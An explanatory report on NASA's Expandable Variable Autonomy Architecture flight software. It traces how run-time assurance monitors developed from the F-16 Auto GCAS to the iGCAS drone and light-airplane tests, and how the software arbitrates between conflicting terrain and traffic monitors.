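# NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture and how it arbitrates among safety monitors

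## Why an aircraft might need several safety monitors

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is flight software from NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center. It sits between an aircraft's flight controls and its usual pilot, which may be a human, an autopilot, a route planner or a learned program. Several small programs, called monitors, run at the same time. Each watches for one hazard, such as terrain or other aircraft, and can take control long enough to avoid it. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, Armstrong developed EVAA in a joint project with the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Mark Skoog, Armstrong's principal investigator for autonomy, led the work.

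EVAA is an attempt to let software fly an aircraft when nobody can show beforehand that the software is safe. Its designers left that software in charge most of the time and surrounded it with simpler software that engineers can check thoroughly. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, a record of the first work under that name in 2011 and 2012, already describes how deterministic systems with higher authority would protect against catastrophic piloting faults, so that the learning parts could have a lower level of certification.

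EVAA's distinctive difficulty is that two safety monitors can trigger at the same moment and call for maneuvers that the aircraft cannot both perform. NASA nicknamed its rule for choosing between them the Moral Compass. Early versions flew on small drones. NASA reports that the pandemic kept the later project's team from completing its flight tests, so the team used simulators instead.

### Software that nobody can trace

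Aviation authorities judge software largely by how its developers made it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write down what the program must do, break that into smaller requirements, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that the code does only what the requirements specify. Authorities require more of this work when a failure could cause more harm. Level A, the strictest level, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

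A neural network breaks the chain of requirements near the bottom. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that a designer normally derives the low-level requirements from the higher ones and gives a reason for each. In a trained network, the low-level requirements are the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, which nobody can trace back to a line in the specification. Test coverage is also less useful. Engineers usually measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but every neuron takes some part in every calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage, which gives almost no evidence of how the network handles untested inputs.

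A neural network that stays fixed after training responds consistently to the same input, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The host Graham Warwick got this wrong when introducing Skoog on Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), saying that machine learning algorithms do not always give the same output for the same input, though he warned that his account was grossly simplified. The FAA calls systems that stay fixed "learned" and separates them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service and which it treats as a matter for research. But consistent responses offer little reassurance if engineers cannot work out what the network will do in a situation outside its training data.

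Regulators have so far kept learned software out of jobs where a failure would kill people. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator will not at first accept machine-learning components at levels A and B, the two most critical. The FAA's trial case was at level D, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It assessed run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk.

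### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and switching to a trusted fallback, instead of proving the system safe beforehand. In normal flight, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft. "Untrusted" means that nobody relies on this controller for safety, though it may perform very well. A monitor continually compares the aircraft's situation with a safety boundary, which Skoog described to Aviation Week as the point where safety needs to take priority over the mission.

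When the aircraft is about to cross that boundary, the RTA switch replaces the untrusted controller's commands with those of a recovery controller. In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, EVAA's ancestor, the untrusted controller is the pilot, and the recovery maneuver is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up. The system locks the pilot out during the maneuver, then returns control to the pilot.

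Most of the engineering difficulty lies in placing the boundary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, so at that instant it satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall". It is nevertheless beyond saving. If the car moves at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at a distance d from the wall it is safe only while

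v² ≤ 2ad.

An aircraft flying at 100 miles per hour and braking at one g needs about 100 meters to stop. A monitor has to intervene no later than the last state from which the recovery still works, because intervening at the wall would be useless.

There is rarely such a simple formula for an aircraft over mountains. One alternative, used by the F-16 system, is to compute during flight the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and to intervene when that path touches the terrain plus a margin. This method works well in changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that the forecast can become less accurate the further ahead it extends. A wide margin protects against forecasting errors but leads to interventions that were not needed to prevent an accident. Pilots will turn the system off if they experience enough of these nuisance activations.

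A switch can give control back as soon as the boundary condition clears, or it can wait until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. Hobbs and colleagues call these designs unlatched and latched, respectively. The F-16 system is latched and continues its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Without such a delay, a controller that has just flown toward a mountain may regain control and resume the same route, and the switch may flip back and forth between that controller and the safety system.

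### Certifying the guard in place of the autopilot

*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of what this arrangement could do for certification. The team, which included Skoog, came from the University of Tulsa, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the FAA and NASA, and focused on small private airplanes. Loss of control accounts for over 40% of fatal accidents in these aircraft, and even a simple autopilot could prevent many of them. But installing a basic two-axis autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and some airplanes were worth less than their autopilots. Much cheaper autopilots existed for experimental aircraft, but they lacked the development records required for certification.

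Their proposal was to shift the burden of certification from the autopilot to the parts that guard against its failures. If an autopilot's worst failure could kill, the monitor, the switch and the recovery system must all meet level A. The autopilot need not, because the certified parts will stop any behavior that would take the aircraft out of its safe region. The claim is that the whole assembly comes with enough evidence for the risk involved, even though the autopilot alone does not. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this also has an economic advantage, because the safety verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it every time somebody updates that controller.

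An obvious objection is that this lets poorly tested software fly. Hook and colleagues reply that the objection assumes conventional software is exhaustively tested and free of defects, which it is not. Certification puts software through quality steps that raise confidence in it. That is a fair point about the existing process, but it does not establish that a monitor makes up the difference, and for this the paper sketches an assurance case, a structured set of claims with the evidence each one needs. In the sketch, the human pilot is the recovery system:

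1. The pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight, and holds the training and license to show it.
2. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
3. The autopilot cannot operate in an unsafe region. The assurance system refuses to engage it there, and disengages it if the aircraft enters such a region for any reason.
4. The autopilot cannot cause entry into an unsafe region, because the assurance system disengages it early enough for the pilot to recover.

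The last claim bears most of the weight, and it depends on three assumptions which recur in every later version of the design.

A monitor needs trustworthy inputs. A certified monitor that receives a false altitude will reach a false conclusion despite correct logic, and if it shares a faulty sensor with the autopilot, both can go wrong together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation unit, which must not cause a ground collision system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The monitor also has to detect the problem early enough for the switch to act and the recovery to take effect. The recovery has to work from wherever the boundary lies. In the 2016 scheme, this requires a qualified pilot with time to understand what has happened and respond. EVAA cannot rely on a pilot in an unpiloted aircraft with no radio link to the ground, so the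 recovery there has to be automatic.

A small experiment at Armstrong tested the scheme. The team fed a drone's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data, which on its own would have sent the drone out of control. A monitor compared each position with the one before, and when the jump exceeded a preset limit, the switch handed the drone to a human pilot. Hook and colleagues call the results limited but successful and report no rates. Their more useful finding was that the monitor tripped several times in each flight, and the handovers became so routine that at times it was unclear who was flying. They concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive alert.

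The paper also acknowledges that the approach in many ways does not align with the processes in DO-178C. The safety argument in that standard is implicit, so anyone who departs from it has to write out a new argument in full, which the paper leaves for later work. A good monitor also does not make a bad autopilot acceptable. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), the first industry standard for such designs, still calls for manufacturers to test the complex software, and says that repeated interventions in one mission may indicate that the software is not performing properly.

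### One monitor for everything, or one for each hazard

So far, this report has described a single monitor with a single boundary. Real aircraft can hit the ground or each other, stray into forbidden airspace, or lose an engine. The natural extension would be one monitor that covers all of these hazards and finds a maneuver that is safe given all of them.

A safety monitor makes certification easier only if it is much simpler than the system it monitors. Skoog objects that combining the logic for every hazard in one boundary-monitoring algorithm defeats this purpose. He told Aviation Week that the algorithm becomes complex too, and "just as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence system". With five hazards, for example, a combined program has to behave correctly for ten possible pairs, as well as for the cases where three coincide.

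EVAA therefore has separate monitors. Skoog's 2016 briefing, *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, limits each module to a single safety function. A later talk by Hook and Skoog, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, contrasts this "functional partitioning" with a single "mother of all" monitor, and favors partitioning because several simple systems are robust and easy to verify. Skoog likens the division to how pilots fly. They check the ground, then the traffic, in a regular scan, and do not try to solve everything at once when a danger is seconds away.

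The case is plausible, but it rests on engineering judgment because neither the talk nor the podcast compares the effort of verifying the two designs. Hobbs and colleagues agree that separate monitors make each component easier to verify and new ones quicker to add, but they note that more of the verification burden then falls on the switch. Somebody still has to decide what happens in each of the ten pairs of hazards, and the individual monitors can no longer do this because each handles only one hazard. The early flight research kept the monitors separate deliberately. Skoog's 2018 briefing, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, lists one objective as evaluating how several monitors interact with no integration between them.

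Skoog's example shows how two monitors can conflict even when both are working correctly. An aircraft is about to collide with another aircraft, and the traffic monitor calls for a turn away from it. There are rocks on that side, so the terrain monitor calls for a turn in the opposite direction, which leads back toward the other aircraft. Each monitor has detected a real hazard, and its maneuver would work if that hazard were the only one.

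With one monitor, the switch needed two positions, and the boundary alone determined which to use. Here the aircraft has reached both boundaries, so the switch needs a position for each monitor and another basis for choosing between them. Blending a left turn with a right turn would be worse than following either command, because the aircraft would fly straight on. Waiting is also dangerous. Designers set collision monitors to activate only when little time remains, to avoid nuisance activations, so two that activate together may leave too little time to handle the hazards one after the other. Each monitor's recovery was guaranteed to work if it started at the boundary, but one of the two will now start late or not at all.

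In November 2025 the defense company Shield AI, working with Skoog's present firm, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, flew a light airplane into a similar scenario, with traffic on its right and terrain also in the way. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, reports that the airplane avoided a collision by turning left and climbing. That one maneuver dealt with both hazards, but in Skoog's podcast example each monitor's escape maneuver leads into the other's hazard, and the switch still has to give one of them control of the aircraft.

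## The fighter ground-collision system that came first, 1980s to the present

EVAA grew out of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which never has to choose between monitors because it guards against a single hazard: a pilot about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. The F-16, F/A-18 and F-22 fleets lost 23 pilots and 29 aircraft to crashes of this kind between 2000 and 2013, according to Suplisson's 2015 US Air Force doctoral dissertation, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*.

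### From a test aid to a fleet system

Auto GCAS began as protection for test pilots. In 1984 a research program called Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI/F-16) was testing automated attacks, in which the aircraft tossed unguided bombs out of a 5 g turn 200 feet above the ground. The engineers added an automatic recovery in case an attack went wrong. That first version assumed the ground was flat, so the team flew over dry lakebeds. A version with a digital terrain map followed in 118 flights from 1991 to 1993.

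The system's first save came in 1995, during further weapons tests. An undetected failure made the automated bombing system start a 5 g barrel roll toward the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at about 420 feet, and the aircraft bottomed out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. The team later calculated that with a half-second delay, the aircraft would have descended another 475 feet, to 185 feet below ground level. This case is closer to EVAA than most later saves because the untrusted controller was software and the pilot was awake.

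In 1997 and 1998, American and Swedish engineers tested the system across the F-16's full range of flight conditions. *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports more than 556 test maneuvers in 49 flights, including dives at mountainsides. Funding for flight tests then ran out before all the work was finished.

The ground-collision system returned after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the military in 2003 to halve its accidents. A Pentagon safety council found that training and cockpit warnings had produced no statistically significant change in the rate of these fighter crashes in 40 years. Swihart, Barfield and Griffin argued in *Design, integration and flight test of an autonomous ground collision avoidance system* (2011) that any further substantial reduction would need systems that take control as well as warn.

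The research program that followed cost about $26 million. Its 103 test flights ended in 2010 and included 1,670 automatic recoveries, "without a single failure" according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter organization. The Air Force began fielding the system on newer F-16s in September 2014 and had it on more than 600 of them by 2016. The F-35 received it in 2019, well ahead of the original target of around 2026 reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics.

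### What the computer does on each pass

Skoog's 2018 briefing shows the system as a loop that starts with the aircraft's state. The trajectory prediction algorithm needs the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and enough information about the surrounding air, to forecast the escape path.

The F-16's only escape maneuver is its roll and pull-up. The pull-up is at 5 g, meaning the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. At low speed the wings cannot produce that much lift, so the forecast allows for weaker pull-ups, down to 2 g.

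The computer also needs the height of the terrain ahead. It uses navigation data to locate the aircraft on a stored map, with heights at points about 90 meters apart, and has no sensor to scan the ground ahead. According to Suplisson, the software selects a fan-shaped area in front of the aircraft, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. The result is a two-dimensional profile that the computer can quickly compare with the escape path.

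The shortcut kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted in canyons. A point high on the canyon wall could set the height for a whole band, so the profile showed an obstacle where the pilot had open air. The engineers added a check that narrows the scan when a pilot appears to be flying low on purpose. This reduced nuisance activations, but it also reduced protection because the narrower scan covers less terrain.

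Neither forecast is exact, so the escape path must clear a buffer above the terrain. As long as it does, the pilot keeps control and the loop repeats with new data. When the path no longer clears the buffer, the computer checks the integrity of its data, commands the recovery, alerts the pilot and records the event.

The pilot's controls are not completely locked during the recovery. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, mentions a pilot override. It also describes a student pilot who passed out in a high-speed maneuver, regained consciousness while the system was rolling the aircraft upright, and added to the pull-up.

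### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers ranked their requirements, and avoiding the ground is at the bottom:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

"Do no harm" means that the system may move the aircraft only when it is highly certain that the maneuver will not make things worse. The integrity checks serve this purpose. Because of this ranking, the system should not intervene when it has reason to distrust its data, even though the pilot may then hit the ground.

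The second requirement outranks the third because a system can't protect pilots who have turned it off. An early ground warning system on US Navy aircraft gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots commonly disabled it before takeoff.

To avoid this, Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. Its designers measured the wait in "time available", the time left before the escape maneuver would no longer work. In 1997, test pilots flew toward the ground and triggered the recovery themselves, going a little lower on each run for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each one. The tests put the boundary between a nuisance and a welcome rescue at 1.5 seconds. The F-16 system may therefore act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which it can still succeed, when a pilot who has not pulled up has probably not seen the danger.

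Pilots may object less to a system that takes the controls than to one that only warns them. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and respond, and at that point an alert pilot often has the situation under control. An automatic recovery doesn't need that extra time. The AFTI/F-16 team reported in 1993 that automating the maneuver let them start it later, which helped to prevent nuisance activations.

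The 1.5-second figure applies to the F-16. Suplisson notes that nobody knew the equivalent for large military aircraft, and that finding it would take similar flight tests for each type.

### How much height a pull-up uses

A simplified calculation shows why the maneuver suits a fighter. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows roughly the arc of a circle. If its speed is V and its wings produce n times its weight in lift, about one part of that lift supports the aircraft and the remaining n − 1 parts bend its path upward. The radius of the arc is then approximately

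R = V²/(g(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the dive is at an angle γ below the horizontal, the height lost before the aircraft is level is approximately

R(1 − cos γ).

Suppose a fighter and a light airplane are both diving at 30 degrees with their wings already level. The speeds and lift limits below are assumed for illustration and do not describe any particular aircraft.

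| | Fighter | Light airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 240 m/s (about 465 knots) | 60 m/s (about 117 knots) |
| Lift limit, n | 5 | 1.8 |
| Radius of the arc | 1,470 m | 460 m |
| Height lost | 197 m | 61 m |
| Time to reach level flight | 3.2 s | 4.0 s |

The light airplane loses less height than the fighter because it is slower. At a quarter of the fighter's speed and the same 5 g, it would lose only 12 meters, but its weak pull-up makes the loss five times as large. It also takes longer than the fighter to level out, and a slow airplane that has just leveled out in front of a ridge may not be able to climb over it. Suplisson argues that aircraft with poor climb performance often do better to turn away from terrain, an option the F-16 system does not have.

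The formula is least reliable about what happens before the pull-up, because it leaves out the pilot's reaction time, the roll to wings level and the time the lift takes to build. In this dive, the fighter loses another 120 meters of altitude for each second of delay, and the light airplane loses another 30. These figures assume a steady dive. In the 1995 incident, a half-second delay at the aircraft's initial speed and angle would have meant losing about 90 feet, but the team's analysis put the loss at 475 because the bombing system was still rolling the aircraft over and pulling it toward the ground.

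The formula also treats speed as constant and the ground as flat. Its n − 1 term is exact only in level flight, so the table's heights are too large by about 2% for the fighter and 8% for the light airplane.

### Saves, disputes and gaps

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This count is undated but is the highest official one available. Lockheed Martin gives an undated count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots; the extra pilot was presumably in a two-seat aircraft. These figures are consistent with earlier totals of nine saves, from Hook and Skoog in early 2020, and 11 F-16 pilots, from NASA about a year later.

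Counting a save requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and the organizations that count saves sometimes disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, relying on a separate Defense Department review, counted only one. In one of the disputed incidents, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot flew the recovery. F-16 incidents are easier to analyze because Lockheed Martin can usually reconstruct them from the system's data, which it could not do for the F-22.

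The system has performed roughly as planners hoped. In 2006, the Pentagon's working group forecast that automatic collision avoidance would save 11 pilots and 17 F-16s between 2011 and 2025. Although the system entered service more than three years into that period, the number of pilots saved has slightly exceeded the forecast, but the number of aircraft has not.

The laboratory repeats a more ambitious claim, that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal crashes of this type. To get this figure, the team sorted past F-16 accidents into nine categories, flew 48 test flights across them, and concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of the accidents. The tests are good evidence about the accidents the team studied, but confirming the figure would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as its saves.

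Some gaps in protection exist because not every aircraft has the system. Popular Science reported in 2022 that only about two-thirds of F-16s had it. Other gaps come from the design. The F-22 has a simpler version that recovers the aircraft when it is about to drop below a minimum altitude set by the pilot. This fixed minimum works over the sea but does not adjust to rising ground. The F-16 system depends on accurate navigation and an accurate map. The team's definition of a preventable accident covers only fully functioning aircraft with the landing gear up, so it excludes crashes after a mechanical failure and those on a normal landing approach.

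The Navy's experience complicates the case for automation, because its fighters had success with a better warning system. The system compared two escape paths and indicated which way the pilot should roll. By 2014 the Navy credited it with six saves and a statistically significant reduction in F-18 crashes. The F/A-18 program office considered automating the recovery but decided that it could not justify the cost of verifying software that could override a pilot. One reason was that the Super Hornet, the newer F/A-18, had not had such a crash since 2004.

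The Navy has since changed its mind. According to budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*, Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In April 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reported that an automatic version of the warning system was ready for older Hornets. That September, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported plans to put Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic-warfare variant.

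### What EVAA took from it

EVAA's collision monitors kept the fighter system's basic pattern, in which a monitor covers one hazard and briefly takes control when the aircraft reaches a single boundary. EVAA also kept the requirement that a rescue first do no harm, and assigns it to the integrity manager.

Skoog's 2018 diagram already shows the loop as a general design. It lists aircraft, weather and missiles as threats alongside terrain, and puts a coupler between the loop and the autopilot so that the same logic can serve different aircraft. One step is titled "Determine Need to Evade & Threat Lethality". The items beneath it concern the closest approach, the time left to evade, the integrity check and the command itself, but none rates how deadly the threat is. A system that guards only against the ground doesn't need such a rating, because it has no other threat to compare with the ground.

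## Ground-collision avoidance on a small drone, 2010 to 2015

After the F-16 test flights ended in 2010, engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center (renamed Armstrong in 2014) moved the fighter's software to a radio-controlled model airplane called DROID, for Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone. In sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011), chief engineer Jack Ryan said the team wanted to show the software working on a hobby-grade drone as well as on a multimillion-dollar fighter.

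DROID flew at about 70 knots and was inexpensive enough to risk losing. The team saw it as a step toward large drones such as Dryden's Ikhana. Skoog, the project manager, also wanted to run the software on a smartphone, since an app might later give private pilots the same protection.

The phone was a Motorola Droid X, which the engineers chose because they could modify its Android operating system. It sent commands to a Piccolo, a small programmable autopilot. The team planned to leave the phone on the ground for the first flights and put it aboard later. Until then, every rescue would depend on a radio link, which hills could block. If the link failed, the Piccolo would fly a holding pattern until it could resume the mission, but this would do little to protect a drone already heading into a hillside. A safety pilot kept the drone in sight and could take over with a handheld transmitter.

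### Why a slow aircraft should often turn

The F-16 system's single pull-up maneuver is poorly suited to many slower aircraft, which can still turn away from a mountain long after it is too late to climb over it.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose that the fighter and light airplane from the earlier dive example are now flying level toward a long ridge whose top is 300 meters above them. An aircraft turning at speed V and bank angle φ follows a circle of radius

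R = V²/(g tan φ),

and by the time it is flying parallel to the ridge, it has moved one radius closer. The fighter turns at 5 g, and the light airplane at a 45-degree bank. The fighter climbs by pulling up at 5 g. The light airplane cannot do this, so the table assumes a steady climb at 5 degrees.

| | Fighter | Light airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 240 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Distance needed to climb over the ridge | 890 m | 3,430 m |
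| Distance needed to turn away | 1,200 m | 370 m |

The fighter can delay a climb longer than a turn, while the light airplane can delay a turn much longer than a climb. The figures leave out reaction time, the roll into the turn and any safety buffer. They also exclude height gained by slowing down, but slowing from 60 to 40 meters per second would gain the light airplane only about 100 of the 300 meters.

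A monitor that could command only the straight climb would have to take control of the light airplane 57 seconds before the ridge. A pilot who planned to turn half a minute later would rightly consider this a nuisance. If the monitor can also command a turn, it can wait until about six seconds before the ridge.

Turning is a poor way to avoid flat ground because the ground is just as high to the side as it is ahead. For this reason, openGCAS, a separate program documented in FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, favors a straight pull-up when an aircraft is descending over flat terrain. Air Force researchers have also flight-tested systems with several escape paths. Trombetta (2016) describes one for heavy aircraft in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, and Gahan (2019) describes another in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision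 Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*.

### Choosing the last escape left

The drone software developed into the improved ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS), which later became EVAA's terrain monitor. Skoog, Prosser and Hook (2017) describe how iGCAS works in *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a patent that NASA applied for in December 2014 and received in April 2017. Some details in the patent may be newer than the drone flights.

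On each pass, the software forecasts escape maneuvers to the left, straight ahead and to the right. Each forecast starts with a delay, during which the aircraft continues as before. The delay covers computing time, the aircraft's slowness to respond, the radio link if the computer is on the ground, and the pilot's reaction time if a person will fly the maneuver. The forecast then models the transition into the maneuver and the steady climb that follows.

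Next, the software looks up the ground beneath each path. In place of the F-16's fan-shaped scan, iGCAS searches a series of circles along each predicted path and takes the highest ground in each circle. The radius of a circle is

r = b + √(e² + d²),

where b is the wingspan, e is the possible error in the aircraft's position, and d is the possible sideways error in the forecast. Skoog and colleagues express the forecast error as an angle, so d grows with distance. With an assumed wingspan and position error of 10 meters each and a forecast error of 5 degrees, the circle's radius is about 30 meters at a point 200 meters ahead, and nearly 100 meters at a point one kilometer ahead. The scan is therefore narrow near the aircraft, where the forecast is most reliable.

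A path is viable while it clears the ground by the required buffer. iGCAS does nothing while any of the three paths is viable. When the last viable path touches its buffer, the system commands that maneuver, which should still clear the ground. FAA VAIL Project calls this the "last man standing" rule. In openGCAS, if two paths fail at once, the straight pull-up normally takes priority, followed by the left turn. iGCAS keeps to its chosen maneuver until a straight recovery would work again, so it is a latched system like the one on the F-16.

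This rule prevents many unnecessary interventions, which makes the monitor tolerable to pilots, but it leaves only one escape by the time the monitor signals for control. That is acceptable if terrain is the only danger. If another aircraft is in the way, the terrain monitor has no alternative escape, so conflicts with other monitors are harder to resolve.

The patent describes a partial remedy in which a system for avoiding other aircraft can send its candidate escapes to iGCAS, which checks whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground at the end of each one. If it could not, iGCAS marks that escape as invalid and the traffic system stops considering it. Escapes from terrain are not checked against traffic in the same way. The remedy also requires the two monitors to exchange information, which was deliberately avoided in EVAA's first flights.

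### Fitting the world's terrain into a phone

The phone held a terrain database of the entire world, according to Aviation Week's *Smartphone-Based Anti-Collision System Tested On UAV*. This needed a new kind of map, because one that recorded a height at every arc-second, or roughly every 30 meters north to south, would take up about 1.7 terabytes by a rough calculation. Each square of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude would contain about 13 million heights, which take up 26 megabytes at two bytes each, and the globe has 64,800 such squares, including the oceans.

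The usual compression ratio was 4:1, which would leave the map at more than 400 gigabytes. NASA's method achieves 5,000:1, according to Tech Briefs, which would reduce the map to about 340 megabytes. Tech Briefs' *Creating the Future* gives a smaller example of a 22-megabyte map that shrinks to 4.4 kilobytes instead of 5.5 megabytes.

The method replaces the grid of heights with flat, tilted tiles, each fitted to the ground by linear regression. Because it is recursive, it presumably divides a tile into smaller ones wherever a single plane fits badly, so a mountain range would need many more tiles than a dry lakebed. The method loses some detail, but engineers can choose where to lose it and keep important areas sharp (Tech Briefs, 2014). NASA patented the technique separately (Skoog, Hook and colleagues, 2018, *Digital map rendering method*).

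In flight, iGCAS keeps only a block of nine half-degree map cells in working memory. It drops cells behind the aircraft and loads new ones ahead. It can hold the terrain at three levels of detail, with heights spaced 1, 3 or 15 arc-seconds apart, and uses the coarser maps for the larger circles. Searching a circle 200 meters across at the finest resolution would add little, because the aircraft could be anywhere inside it.

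In *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*, NASA claims that its maps have 100 to 1,000 times the fidelity of those in existing systems. NASA was probably comparing them with the coarser maps in civil warning systems. The comparison cannot be with the F-16's map, whose points are about 90 meters apart, because the finest iGCAS map, with points 30 meters apart, has only nine times as many points for the same area.

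### Adapting the software to another aircraft

The logic for forecasting a path and comparing it with the ground is the same for a drone and a fighter, but the two aircraft roll, turn and climb at different rates. iGCAS keeps these rates in a configuration file, so engineers can adapt it to another aircraft without rewriting the common code. In the app, a pilot can retrieve the rates by entering the airplane's tail number. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog later listed the separation of common code from aircraft-specific data among EVAA's core principles.

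FAA VAIL Project recommends setting the parameters of openGCAS's model by flying or simulating the escape maneuvers many times and fitting the model to some of the runs. Engineers then test it against the remaining runs, which would expose a model that merely reproduces the data used to build it. They must repeat this work for each type of aircraft. Checking the model is critical because an overly optimistic forecast delays the escape maneuver.

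Small aircraft may also lack some of a fighter's sensors. Skoog and colleagues describe several ways to compensate. For example, the software can estimate the bank angle from speed and rate of turn. If it has no usable bank data, the patent allows it to assume that the wings are level or to use a small value such as 20 degrees. An aircraft actually in a steep left bank would then take longer to begin a right turn than the software predicts.

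The last piece is the coupler, which turns the chosen escape maneuver into settings for an ordinary autopilot. It can set a target altitude or rate of climb for a climb, and a heading, rate of turn or waypoint for a turn. If the aircraft has an automatic throttle, the coupler selects full power.

This makes the software much easier to install, because an aircraft does not need new flight controls, but it also makes the rescue depend on the autopilot. If the autopilot has failed, or responds more gently than modeled, a correct decision by the monitor may not save the aircraft. Certifying only the monitor and the switch is therefore not enough, because the autopilot is part of the recovery system. DROID's safety pilot guarded against this risk during the tests.

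### The drone flights

The tests ended in May 2012 with two flights near a dry lake among desert hills northeast of Edwards Air Force Base in California. By then, the phone was aboard the drone. In an account reprinted from NASA, Unmanned Systems Technology lists the runs:

- five runs toward mountainous terrain, in each of which the system pulled the drone up
- five ridge crossings, with and without the choice of several escape paths
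- a patrol around the valley in each direction, using a single escape path

Skoog reported that the system consistently started its recoveries close to the last possible moment, even though the drone repeatedly lost contact with the ground station just as it needed to avoid the mountain. This was the most useful result for EVAA, because an aircraft flying beyond radio range has to avoid terrain without help from the ground.

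Having several escape paths also led to noticeably fewer nuisance activations than having a single path. This is expected from the geometry of slow aircraft, but NASA's account doesn't include counts for either mode or figures for how closely the drone passed the ground. NASA's photo caption *DROID* (2012) describes one recovery as a hard right climbing turn away from a rocky ridge.

Skoog's 2018 briefing identifies a single run, the sixth event of flight 18, which the drone flew at 45 knots with a 100-foot terrain buffer. If the team numbered its flights in order, there were at least 18. At that speed and a 45-degree bank, the drone's turn radius was about 55 meters, so it could get very close to a hillside before it had to turn.

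Five successful pull-ups in a row show that the system can work, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail. A system that failed one time in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all five. The earlier flights add to the evidence, but calculating a failure rate would require the result of every attempt.

In those last two flights, a computer in the ground station van had cooling problems, and the drone's left actuator, a motor that moves a control surface, stopped responding. The team took the wing apart, found that wires had separated, and repaired them in the field. A terrain monitor is little help with an actuator fault because its forecasts assume that the aircraft will respond to commands. In EVAA, the integrity manager later handled checks of the aircraft's health.

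The team also used the flights to collect data on how hills affect the wind. Air sinking on the downwind side of a ridge can cancel a slow climb. The light airplane in the earlier calculation climbs at only about 5 meters per second, so a downdraft of the same speed would leave it flying level toward the hillside. The iGCAS patent therefore includes a way to estimate downdrafts from the horizontal wind and the shape of the terrain.

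### From the drone to a light airplane

By the end of 2014, NASA had also flown the software in a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine private airplane. Its avionics sent flight data wirelessly to a mobile device running the software. NASA used the drone and SR22 flights to show that an app was feasible, study how each aircraft performed the escape maneuvers, and evaluate both protection and false warnings. Skoog and colleagues describe the evaluations as limited and the results as promising. Rates of protection and nuisance activations were not measured until later tests of light airplanes.

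The app can warn the pilot when no suitable autopilot is connected to it. One screen appears when any of the three paths would bring the aircraft within 15 seconds of hitting terrain, and shows the time remaining to the left, to the right and straight ahead. A second screen appears when time has run out on all three. According to a caption in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, it shows the pilot which way to bank. Existing civil systems warned pilots about terrain but left them to work out how to avoid it.

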